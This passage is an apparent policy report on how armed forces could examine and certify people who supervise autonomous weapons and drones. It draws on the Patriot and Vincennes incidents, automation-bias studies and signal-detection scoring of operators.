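His advice to judge a surprise on its merits also applies only to flying. He expects agents one day to control the aircraft from engine start to the return to base, except for selecting targets and using weapons. An aircraft used that way would be semi-autonomous under the directive. The four drones choose their own targets, and it would be dangerous to tolerate an unexpected choice of target as readily as an unexpected turn.

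### The draft manuals for collaborative combat aircraft

Air Combat Command, the part of the US Air Force that prepares its fighter units, has drafted three volumes of flying operations manuals for these aircraft. Search, who works at the command's headquarters, reviewed them. They were still drafts when he wrote on 1 September 2026, and Air Force headquarters was changing its own flying publications to accommodate the aircraft.

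He does not say whether the drafts set standards for training and testing the people who direct the aircraft, but they probably do, because the Air Force normally issues three volumes for each type of aircraft, covering training, evaluation criteria and operating procedures. If the new set follows that pattern, the second volume would be the closest thing yet to a written standard for examining people who direct autonomous combat aircraft. Search's complaint would still apply, since he has read the drafts and maintains that no guidance teaches operators to judge an agent's unexpected actions.

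The aircraft are further along. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that Anduril and General Atomics won production contracts in June 2026 and that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032. In October an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to one of Anduril's YFQ-44As, and the aircraft's software determined how to carry them out. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), a July exercise in Nevada was meant to develop operating procedures. The Experimental Operations Unit, which tries out the aircraft before ordinary squadrons get them, practised servicing the jets, refuelling them, loading inert missiles and relaunching them. It also flew them alongside crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios.

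Services normally order aircraft before the manuals are final, so the sequence isn't alarming in itself. But the usual format may not suit these aircraft. Air Force qualifications are tied to a type of aircraft, whereas all the collaborative aircraft share a core of autonomy software, and the person directing them might be in a fighter, a tanker or a ground station. A major software update to one aircraft may therefore change an operator's work more than a move from the YFQ-42A to the YFQ-44A would. Search's manual would be tied to the software, and a qualification based on it could be too.

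### Deveraux's credential for operators and planners

The most developed proposal is Deveraux's *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), which the US Army War College published in January 2026. Deveraux complains that the Pentagon's directive covers how to get an autonomous weapon approved for development but gives little guidance on how to use one. He notes that the word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. His replacement has four parts: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

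To certify operators, Deveraux proposes making one organisation responsible for doctrine and training for these weapons. In the Army, this could be its artillery or aviation training centre. The organisation would oversee a new *additional skill identifier*, a code in a soldier's personnel record showing that she has a particular skill. The other services would have equivalent codes. The Army already has a code for engineers who work on autonomous systems, but the new one would be for people who use the weapons.

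Deveraux suggests modelling the course on the one for joint fires observers, soldiers who help direct artillery and air attacks. That course combines classroom work with evaluated simulator missions that test whether candidates can adapt to complicated situations. The model is sensible but modest, because an observer normally passes target information to a joint terminal attack controller and leaves the decision to him. Deveraux's operators would launch weapons that choose their own targets, although a commander would have to authorise the launch.

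The most consequential part of Deveraux's scheme is that nobody would have to watch each engagement once a staff trained and certified on these weapons had planned a lawful attack. He argues that this planning supplies the human judgement that policy requires. He borrows the principle from Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, who holds that a weapon's use meets the standard when it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to make a lawful attack. In Deveraux's view, a human is always in control because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it.

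Deveraux's certificate would therefore help justify leaving decisions to the machine after launch, whereas a pilot's qualification lets her make decisions in the air. Under his framework, the crew with the four drones might not need a veto. The important test would be for the staff who chose the search area, the permitted targets and the time limit. Testing them would help fill the gap that the directive leaves on the commander's side. Much would also depend on the planning examination, because there might be no later check to catch a mistake in the plan.

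The other three parts supply some checks. Commanders at different levels could release different weapons, with joint task forces or divisions controlling the most controversial ones and brigades or even battalions controlling others. A checklist would require staff to set flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. Policy could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that resemble civilian ones. The ban on attacking such vehicles would have saved the farm lorry regardless of the operator's skill. Deveraux opposes allowing only unmistakable targets, such as tracked vehicles, because that would make the weapons much less useful. After an unintended attack, units would have to report and investigate it, perhaps through a mishap database like the one for aviation safety.

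Official statements support Deveraux. He quotes the American delegation to the United Nations talks, which said in 2021 that personnel should "be certified by relevant authorities". But his section on certification is less than two pages long and doesn't give a syllabus, a pass mark or an expiry date. He offers the whole framework as a way to focus discussion rather than an exhaustive design.

### Qualified users, qualified units and days to proficiency

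A 2023 opinion article in TIME uses military practice as a model for regulating civilian AI, but does not address autonomous weapons. It was written by Emelia Probasco and Dewey Murdick, both of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (CSET, *What We Can Learn About Regulating AI from the Military*, 2023). They note that the American military gives powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of people, most of them under 30, and limits the risk by regulating the technology, the users and the units. They want governments to treat civilian AI in a similar way. Vetted and trained users would get access to potentially dangerous systems, and people doing the riskiest work, such as designing biological agents, might need a personal identifier like a driving licence number.

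Probasco and Murdick do not propose a certificate for people who operate autonomous weapons. Their best contribution is an example of a qualification that no individual can earn. Before a deployment, an aircraft carrier and its assigned pilots must show that they can operate together. The pilots' individual qualifications are not enough, because landing on a moving deck also depends on the ship's crew. Probasco and Murdick also point out that a naval officer authorized to release weapons must still ask the captain before launching certain kinds. A certificate for a drone crew could likewise make them eligible to supervise attacks without entitling them to start one.

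They admit that qualifications bring bureaucracy, keep some people out and may not stop anyone who means harm. They would first collect data on incidents, then test different schemes in different places. Armed forces could follow the same order with autonomous weapons, since examiners need to know which mistakes operators make before they can write a good test.

*Speed to Fielding Is Not Speed to Combat Power*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes making *time to proficiency* a formal requirement for weapons, alongside range and reliability. This is the number of days an operator takes to learn to use a system effectively in realistic conditions. The proposal comes from a former Army air defender, now a vice president at the defence contractor Leonardo DRS, who wants to put the pressure on the people who buy and build the weapon. He discloses his commercial interest in how the government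 writes requirements. He also expects the objection that he is adding a hurdle when the Pentagon is trying to remove them, and replies that a weapon its unit can't yet use has not really arrived, because the delay has moved to the unit, where nobody counts it.

Unlike the other proposals, his requirement would give designers a reason to build a screen that operators can learn quickly. It also needs an examination to determine the day an operator became proficient. A programme office that ran this examination would have a strong incentive to make it easy.

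### Certifying the weapon instead

M. L. Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, thinks that demands for human control ask too much of people. Her essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) describes two disasters in which people had control. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft knew about the helicopters, but the colleague talking to the F-15 pilots did not. One investigation found 130 human errors. In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had given its crew the wrong coordinates, and the crew had no realistic way to know.

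Cummings proposes two certifications. In the first, a senior decision-maker would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions under which it remains so. In the second, the manufacturer and the military would have to prove that the weapon can identify and attack such a target better than people could in similar circumstances. A weapon that passed could attack without anyone controlling it in real time. She thinks the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. In 2019 she judged computer vision far too unreliable for moving targets that appear without warning. That judgement needs rechecking after seven years of progress, but the standard still applies. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents caused by their products.

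Cummings and Ramos both base their arguments on attacks on friendly forces, and both accept autonomous weapons in simple surroundings. In more complex surroundings, Cummings, at least in 2019, wanted people to identify targets. Cummings believes that if machines improve, commanders would have a duty to use the better machine, but Ramos thinks no amount of data will let machines match people in close ground combat.

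Her standard is harder to apply than it looks, because testers can't show that a weapon beats people until they have measured how well people do. They would need operators of known skill, realistic scenarios and an agreed way to count errors, which are most of what an operator's examination requires. She also concedes that engineers did not know how to test machine-learning systems for mistakes they might make in unforeseen conditions, and she leaves the international standards for others to write.

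*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further and argues that in real operations supervisors come to approve the machine's choices without really checking them, because they trust it too readily and have too little time. If that is true of every crew, certifying crews is pointless, but an examination would be a good way to find out. If nearly all the candidates fail to stop the attack on the farm lorry, the examiner has learned that the weapon's design relies on a check that people can't perform.

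Fugger, another advocate of certification, would borrow airworthiness rules, under which an authority approves an aircraft's design, inspectors confirm that each aircraft matches it, and significant changes need new approval. This approach has the advantage that armed forces already have offices that do this work. However, airworthiness concerns whether a machine can fly without endangering people by accident, so a drone could meet the standard and still attack a farm lorry.

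British military aviation broadly divides safety into two duties. Designers and maintainers must make an aircraft "safe to operate", and those who fly it must "operate safely". Senior officers called *duty holders* are personally accountable for the risk to life. British work on autonomous machines treats the two duties as merging when the machine decides. If software chooses to attack the lorry, that choice is both a product of the design and an act of operation, so neither an engineer's certificate nor an operator's covers it fully. This suggests that one named officer should be accountable for the combination, even if the machine and the crew are certified separately.

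### Handlers and working animals

The handler approach is modeled on how people work with animals. A dog handler doesn't control the dog's every movement and cannot ask it to explain itself. She learns how it behaves, notices when something is wrong and decides whether to send it in. Search made the same comparison when he described how one keystroke changed his job from flying an aircraft to supervising one.

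Working dogs also offer a precedent for certifying a pair. American military police normally certify a dog and its handler together, and even a good dog has to qualify again with a new handler. The examiner hides explosives, watches the team search and counts what it finds. If the dog signals correctly and the handler misreads it, the team fails just as it would if the dog had smelled nothing. A test of the drone crew could likewise score whether an attack happened, without first dividing the blame between human and machine.

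The analogy between dogs and drones has limits. Dogs differ from one another, so experience with one only partly carries over to the next, whereas a thousand drones running the same software should behave much alike. That makes certification easier, because an operator could change drones without being certified again. But a software update can change a drone's behavior overnight, and a dog's behavior does not change that suddenly. People have also learned over thousands of years to read a dog's signs of doubt, while a notice on an operator's screen may not show that the system is uncertain.

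Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose in *War Elephants* that human "AI Operators" manage autonomous weapons together with machine "Proxy Operators", so that the abilities of people and software complement each other. This might ease the demands on attention, since one person can't watch four drones equally well. But an examiner would also have to certify the proxy, because if it filters the notices that reach the operator, she can stop only the attacks it shows her.

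### How developed the proposals are

| Proposal | What officials would approve | Who would decide | What approval would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deveraux | Operators and planning staff | A lead organisation in each service or for the whole department | Launching the weapon after lawful planning, on a commander's authority |
| Search | Levels of risk for an agent's tasks | The Air Force, with combat aircrew settling the categories | Giving the agent freedom to act within those levels |
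| Probasco and Murdick in TIME | Civilian AI users and their organisations | Government agencies or professional bodies | Access to powerful AI systems |
| Time to proficiency in War on the Rocks | A weapons programme | Officials who set and check its requirements | Counting the system as ready for use |
| Cummings in Technology and Society | The target and the weapon's design | Senior decision-makers for the target; industry and the military for the weapon | Attacking without real-time human control |

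None of these proposals is a worked-out scheme like the Air Force's system for pilots. Deveraux comes closest. He names possible organisations, a credential and a course to copy, and says what the credential would allow, though someone would still have to write the examination. Search argues in detail for a manual but does not propose a certificate. Cummings sets a clear standard for the weapon but leaves open how to measure it. The time-to-proficiency idea is a single requirement. Only a few lines of Probasco and Murdick's article, on how the military qualifies its own people, bear on weapon operators. Airworthiness rules and duty holders are working systems that would need adapting, and the handler approach is mainly a helpful analogy.

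The Norwegian drone course is more concrete than any of these proposals because its candidates took an examination, but their drones were unarmed. The three draft volumes for collaborative combat aircraft may be even more concrete if they include the usual evaluation criteria.

The proposals also require different skills of an operator, and someone who excels at one may be poor at the others. Deveraux's certified staff must foresee what the weapon will meet after launch. Search's operator must recognise when an odd manoeuvre is a good one. The crew with the four drones must catch a wrong target in the seconds before an attack.

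## The skills an examination would test

Supervising an autonomous weapon takes at least nine skills. The operator must know the weapon's operating envelope and typical failures, and set limits on area, time and targets before she activates it. While it runs, she must notice when conditions fall outside that envelope, distinguish unexpected but useful behavior from a malfunction, apply the law of war to an ambiguous target, and stop a wrong attack in time. She must also cope with a lost link, divide her attention among several machines, and hand control to another operator. No armed force appears to have published a test of all nine skills, so the tasks and pass marks suggested here are illustrations.

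The US Army's Patriot missile crews had a certification process in 2003, but it did not test several of these skills well.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system of radars, launchers and control stations that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

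In the first case, the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Patriot units were allowed to fire at such missiles in self-defence. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the British Ministry of Defence found that the battery's communications suite was still in transit. Its absence made it harder for the crew to check what they were shooting at.

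Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a launch. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* how the next shooting happened anyway. Electromagnetic interference created a false radar track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F-18 instead.

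Accounts differ on how much Patriot did on its own. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in the CSET report *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. Hawley writes that the batteries that shot down the F-18 were in automatic mode. Both accounts can be right if the confirmed shot was the one at the Tornado.

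Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot crews, and the CSET report describes operators biased toward "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the Army's admission, in a briefing, that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of their skills for tracking everything else in the sky had atrophied.

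That was poor preparation for Iraq. In its official review, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The roughly 60 Patriot units in the field may have had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could kill someone.

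The board identified three shortfalls. The radio system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The various air-defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky. Patriot's displays, software and largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It did not want to abandon automation, and it judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success.

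Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The general in charge of air defence artillery asked the laboratory to investigate. *Not by Widgets Alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that he was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Hawley, who led the investigation, was not surprised by the shootings because he had warned of the danger in an unpublished 1992 paper. He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared crews to oversee it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

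His most awkward finding for advocates of certification is that Patriot training had focused too much on getting crews certified. Units judged crews' readiness by their performance in rote drills, so a crew could join the rotation without learning to question a radar track. If the new examination for drone crews is also a set of drills, it will probably produce the same result, and commanders will trust the crews more than they should.

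The Army later taught Patriot crews that the system can be wrong and how to query it about a doubtful track, and added incidents like those of 2003 to the training. But when Hawley wrote in 2017, the courses were not much longer, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. Similar incidents kept occurring in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the planned scenario. An examiner should therefore include events that the candidates have never rehearsed.

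### The Navy's approach to Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles and can do much the same as Patriot, including firing without a human command. Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, but Aegis crews can switch on different kinds of automation separately. One set of rules identifies radar tracks, another removes clutter from the display, a third alerts the crew to threats so that they can fire manually, and a fourth fires automatically.

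The two services also prepare their people differently. Kahn and colleagues found that the Navy prefers human decisions and assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. In terms of the nine skills, the Navy taught its crews about a typical machine failure, while the Army taught its own to trust the machine.

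The Navy's approach didn't prevent a worse disaster. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

These accidents are too few to show which service has the better approach, particularly since ships and land batteries work in different surroundings. But they do show that an examination must include cases in which the machine is right. If every test case contained a machine error, a candidate could pass by rejecting everything, and might later repeat the Vincennes crew's mistake. The examiner should look for *calibrated reliance*, which means accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

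### Skills before the weapon starts

The tactical director in the F-18 case either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. To test *knowledge of the envelope and typical failures*, an examiner could describe ten combinations of operating mode, settings and weather. The candidate would predict what the drones will do in each, and the examiner would then run each combination in a simulator. To pass, the candidate might have to correctly predict every combination that leads to an attack and at least eight of the ten overall. The Air Force similarly distinguishes its exams on memorised emergency drills from its other written exams.

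The operator would also need to explain the predictions. Hawley argues that automation often increases the need for training, because an operator can only intervene well if she understands how the software reaches its decisions. If a drone tends to mistake long pipes on a farm lorry for rocket tubes, she should know this before launch and be able to say what she would look for.

*Setting limits on area, time and targets* is a skill the operator shares with her commander. The Army failed to set such limits when it decided to use Patriot's automatic mode. The mode came from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where it was unlikely to hit a friendly aircraft. Early guidance told Patriot units not to use the mode, but the Army reversed this after the 1991 Gulf War.

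For the crew with the four drones, the examiner could provide a commander's order, a weather forecast, a map showing a clinic, and the information that farmers use the main road after dawn. The candidate would set the search area, the permitted targets and the time when the drones must stop. The examiner would then run her plan many times in the simulator with nobody supervising the drones, so that quick reactions could not rescue a bad plan. She might pass if no drone leaves the authorised area or attacks a protected site in any run, and if the drones still find most of the real targets. The last requirement would stop her from passing by choosing a small, empty search area.

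### Skills while the weapon is running

A weapon might not sound an alarm when *conditions have left the envelope*. In 2003, Patriot's software kept working as designed even though conditions differed from the heavy missile attack it was suited to. An examiner could let fog thicken slowly until the drones see less well than in any of their tests. In another run, families could begin to flee along a road that was empty at launch. The candidate might have to suspend attacks within two minutes of the change. She should also do a run in which the weather worsens but stays within the tested limits, where the correct response is to let the drones continue.

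*Telling a useful surprise from a malfunction* is the skill Search wants his manual to teach. An examiner could show six unexpected manoeuvres, three that improve the search and three that are faults. The candidate could check the drone's reported mode, position and sensor readings before deciding whether to stop each one. A reasonable standard would be to stop all three faults and allow at least two of the improvements. This tolerance should apply only to how the drones move, not to what they attack.

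The examination would also test whether the candidate can *apply the law of war to an ambiguous target*. In general, an attacker must cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In the simulator, an ambulance could park beside a real rocket launcher, or a launcher's crew could walk away from it with their hands up. The candidate would allow each attack, stop it or ask her commander, and explain her decision afterwards.

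A pass standard is hard to set here because lawyers may disagree about the answer. A panel of military lawyers could judge every scene in advance. The candidate would have to stop every attack that the panel unanimously considered unlawful. Where the panel disagreed, the examiner would grade only whether she noticed the relevant facts and could explain her choice, so that she would not fail for disagreeing with one lawyer.

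A candidate must also be able to *stop an engagement in time*. To test this, the examiner needs to know the last moment at which a stop command still works. Suppose a drone notifies the crew 20 seconds before it attacks and takes three seconds to break off. The operator then has 17 seconds to see the notice, check the picture, decide and press the button. The examiner could mix *seeded errors*, which are deliberate machine mistakes, with correct notices and require the candidate to stop each obvious one within that time. If the weapon allows only two seconds, a failure reflects the weapon's speed rather than the candidate's skill.

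The examination should also test how candidates handle orders from other people. The tactical director meant his order only as preparation, but it led to a launch. An examiner could have a commander give an equally unclear order during the exercise. The candidate should ask what the commander wants before changing anything that could lead to an attack.

### Lost links, several machines and handovers

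When the *link to a drone fails*, the operator has to know what the drone will do. It might return, circle, keep searching or finish an attack. Nelson wanted operators of ordinary pre-programmed drones to be tested on this, and the knowledge matters more if the drone can choose targets. The examiner could first cut only the video, and later cut the controls as well. The candidate would have to state what the drone will do and for how long, warn anyone in its path, and check its condition before letting it resume attacks.

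Operators can also lose contact with other people. The Defense Science Board noted that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", sometimes with a weak connection even to its battalion. So the examiner should also cut the link to headquarters just after a report that friendly troops may have entered the area. The candidate might fail if she keeps allowing attacks under the old orders.

*Dividing attention among several machines* would be tested by comparing how well the candidate supervises one drone, then two, then all four. At each stage, the drones would send the same mix of correct and mistaken notices, sometimes two within five seconds of each other. If she catches the obvious mistakes with two drones but misses some with four, the certificate could allow her to supervise two. This would be more useful than simply failing her, though it might not suit a unit that planned to give every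 crew four drones.

A test of *handing over to another operator* could build on the Norwegian course, whose candidates swapped roles halfway through their test. The examiner could make the swap harder by ordering it when one drone has a doubtful target, another has lost its link and a third has a new boundary. Just after the swap, the examiner would freeze the screens and ask the incoming operator for each drone's mode, limits and unresolved problems. The operator should get all of them right. Both operators should also name the same person as responsible for stopping an attack.

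### Whether knowledge and training reduce automation bias

Automation bias could undermine most of these skills. An operator may know every failure the manual describes and still accept the machine's answer when she is busy. Experiments suggest that some people resist the bias better than others, but they have not shown that training is the reason.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. They had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds, they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

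People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the strongest. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, while people who know more also understand its limits. If training has the same effect, a short introduction to the drones could make soldiers more credulous.

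But the study measured what people already knew about AI without training them, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. The percentages also include both good and bad changes, so a higher figure does not necessarily indicate bias. More encouragingly, among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with a stronger AI background used the advice better. Their accuracy approached 70 percent, compared with about 50 percent for those with the weakest background.

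In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared these cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier study who had attended university and were 25 or younger. When the AI gave wrong advice that participants could check by eye, the cadets changed their answer to match it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

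The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that it had undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing and training were still under way. The civilians' figures were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Knowing a system's operating envelope can affect what an operator does only if she pays attention to such information, as the cadets did.

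West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, and Kahn and colleagues think this may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The academy selects its students, and all the cadets attended an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier. The cadets also did much better on the practice questions, answering 77 percent correctly against the civilians' 52 percent. In the statistical model, neither practice scores nor knowledge of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, which makes it less likely that lessons about AI protected the cadets.

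Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in roughly 45 percent of the rounds they counted. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of rounds is about the number expected if they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would count as having rejected good advice.

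Participants in the experiment gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, but the drone crew sees the drones' answer first. An operator who has not yet formed a view may find it harder to disagree. The study also did not test whether people miss a danger when the machine fails to flag it.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 literature review, concluding that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training and instructions can't prevent it. They also found that people become complacent about automation mainly when they have several tasks at once, and that simple practice doesn't cure this. The cadet study doesn't refute them, because the cadets still followed about one piece of wrong advice in twelve and had only one task.

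### Screening for automation bias

If training can't remove the bias, certifying operators might only give official approval to a bad arrangement. Hawley comes close to this view. After decades with Patriot, he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex one reliably. *Hands on the Trigger*, a report from the advocacy group ARI, argues that software which fails in unusual situations, or whose reasoning people can't follow, is a design problem. By the time a weapon reaches its operators, the conditions for real oversight are largely fixed. ARI therefore wants certification to expose those design choices before the government awards a contract.

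Past accidents give this argument some support. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Patriot shootings and the Vincennes disaster partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It also covers the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. An examination might have revealed that the McCain's sailors found the controls confusing, but the Navy would still have needed to redesign them.

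Advocates of certification can answer that an examination is still useful for screening, just as air forces test pilots' eyesight even though flying lessons don't improve it. An examiner could identify candidates who accept obvious machine errors and keep them away from the weapon, whether or not a course could have helped them. This works only if some people are consistently better than others at resisting the bias. The cadet study can't show that. It found a clear difference between the groups, but each cadet probably saw only about one piece of wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, which is too little to judge whether a particular cadet is reliable.

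Screening also depends on the test resembling the job. The general who asked for the Patriot study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Emergencies take up much more of an examination. A candidate who sees twenty notices in an hour, five of them wrong, soon learns to expect errors, but on deployment she may see no errors for months. Two wrongful shots among about 60 Patriot units in 2003 suggest that most crews never had to stop a wrongful shot during the campaign.

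An operator probably becomes less careful when her drone goes a long time without errors. Kahn and colleagues' cadet study cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when a machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator could therefore supervise a more reliable drone less well. Hawley adds that operators lose skills they rarely use, and that simulator sessions can't easily make up for this because extreme situations are hard to reproduce.

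No published study seems to follow weapon operators from an examination through months of quiet duty, so no one knows how well examination results predict later performance. If everyone's performance declined by a similar amount, the examination would still identify the best people, but the pass mark would have to be higher to allow for the decline. It would be worse if some people declined much faster than others, because the examination could then select the wrong people. Someone who performs very well during an eventful hour might be the first to stop looking at the screen in the third week of duty.

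For now, the case for using the examination to reject candidates is stronger than the case for using it to approve them. A candidate who misses obvious errors when she is rested and expects to find them is unlikely to catch them when she is tired and expects none. A candidate who passes has shown only that she can catch them under good conditions. To learn whether scores predict performance on duty, an armed force could plant errors in ordinary watches one, three and six months after the examination, with the weapon unable to fire, and compare the results with the original scores. Crews at quiet air-defence sites would be good subjects because they already spend long hours watching a machine that is nearly always right.

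## Scoring the person and the machine together

After an examination with seeded errors, the examiner has a list of the attacks the candidate stopped and the ones she allowed. The simplest score is the share of cases in which the candidate and the drones together got the right result, but it can pass a bad operator or fail a good one.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose the four drones announce 200 engagements during the examination. In 190 of them the target is a real military vehicle, and in the other 10 it is something else, such as a farm lorry. Operator A stops none of them, so the team is right 95 percent of the time. Operator B stops 8 of the 10 wrong engagements, but also 12 of the 190 right ones, so her team is right in 186 cases, or 93 percent. If the pass mark is 94 percent, Operator A passes and Operator B fails, even though Operator A's team would have scored the same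 if Operator A had not been watching.

This happens because accuracy treats a missed target and a wrongful engagement as equally bad. If a wrongful engagement counts ten times as much as a missed target, Operator A causes 100 points of harm. Operator B causes 32 points, with 20 from the two wrongful engagements she let through and 12 from the targets she missed.

The factor of ten is only an example, and the ranking doesn't depend on it much. Operator B prevents eight wrongful engagements but causes 12 missed targets, so she does less harm whenever a wrongful engagement counts more than 1.5 times as much as a missed target. The ratio may be lower for some missions, such as defending a ship under missile attack, where one missed missile could kill the whole crew. Commanders should therefore fix the weights for each mission before the test. Otherwise a unit short of operators could choose the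 weights afterwards to suit its candidates.

Two more operators show how little accuracy reveals:

| Operator | Wrong engagements stopped, of 10 | Right engagements stopped, of 190 | Team accuracy | Points of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 95% | 100 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 93% | 32 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 93% | 86 |
| D | 10 | 190 | 5% | 190 |

Operator C's team is exactly as accurate as Operator B's but does nearly three times the harm. Operator D stops every attack, which prevents wrongful ones but makes the drones useless.

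### Separate scores for catching errors and for needless stops

The examiner can avoid the problem by using two scores. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong engagements that the operator stops, and the *needless-stop rate* is the share of right engagements that she stops. Operator B has a catch rate of 80 percent and a needless-stop rate of 6.3 percent. Operator A has zero on both. Because the catch rate excludes the 190 right engagements, they no longer obscure her failure to stop any of the 10 wrong ones.

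Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, uses these two rates to describe how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who have to notice an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Here the signal is a wrong notice. Wrong notices look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The operator stops an attack when her suspicion passes some threshold.

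The theory separates how well she can tell the two groups apart from how suspicious she must be before she acts. The first is her *sensitivity*, written d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(needless-stop rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Operator B's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−1.53), or about 2.4, and Operator C's is about 1.0. A sensitivity of zero means an operator stops wrong engagements at the same rate as right ones.

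The threshold is her *criterion*, c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It is 0.3 for Operator B and 1.4 for Operator C. Both values are positive, so both operators lean towards letting attacks proceed, Operator C much more strongly. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that equal performance can also conceal different thresholds among analysts who use AI.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed target, an operator should stop an attack whenever she thinks the chance that it is wrong exceeds one in eleven. An instructor can explain that rule in a morning. But even if Operator C followed it perfectly, the harm from her decisions would fall only from 86 points to about 79, because she can't tell valid targets from wrong ones well enough. She needs training in recognising targets, a better screen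 or a different job. Operator B is already within a point of the best result that her sensitivity allows.

The formula also doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, so researchers usually replace a zero with half a case, as *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) describes. For Operator A, that means half a stop out of 10 and half a stop out of 190, which gives her a sensitivity of about 1.1. She would outscore Operator C even though she never intervened. The examiner should look at the raw rates first and fail anyone who never intervenes.

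Sensitivity also depends on the display, so the score describes an operator using a particular display. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that people can detect a problem only if the relevant cues are accessible, observable and timely. If the drone's picture is too small to show what the lorry is carrying, every candidate will score badly.

### Reliance scores

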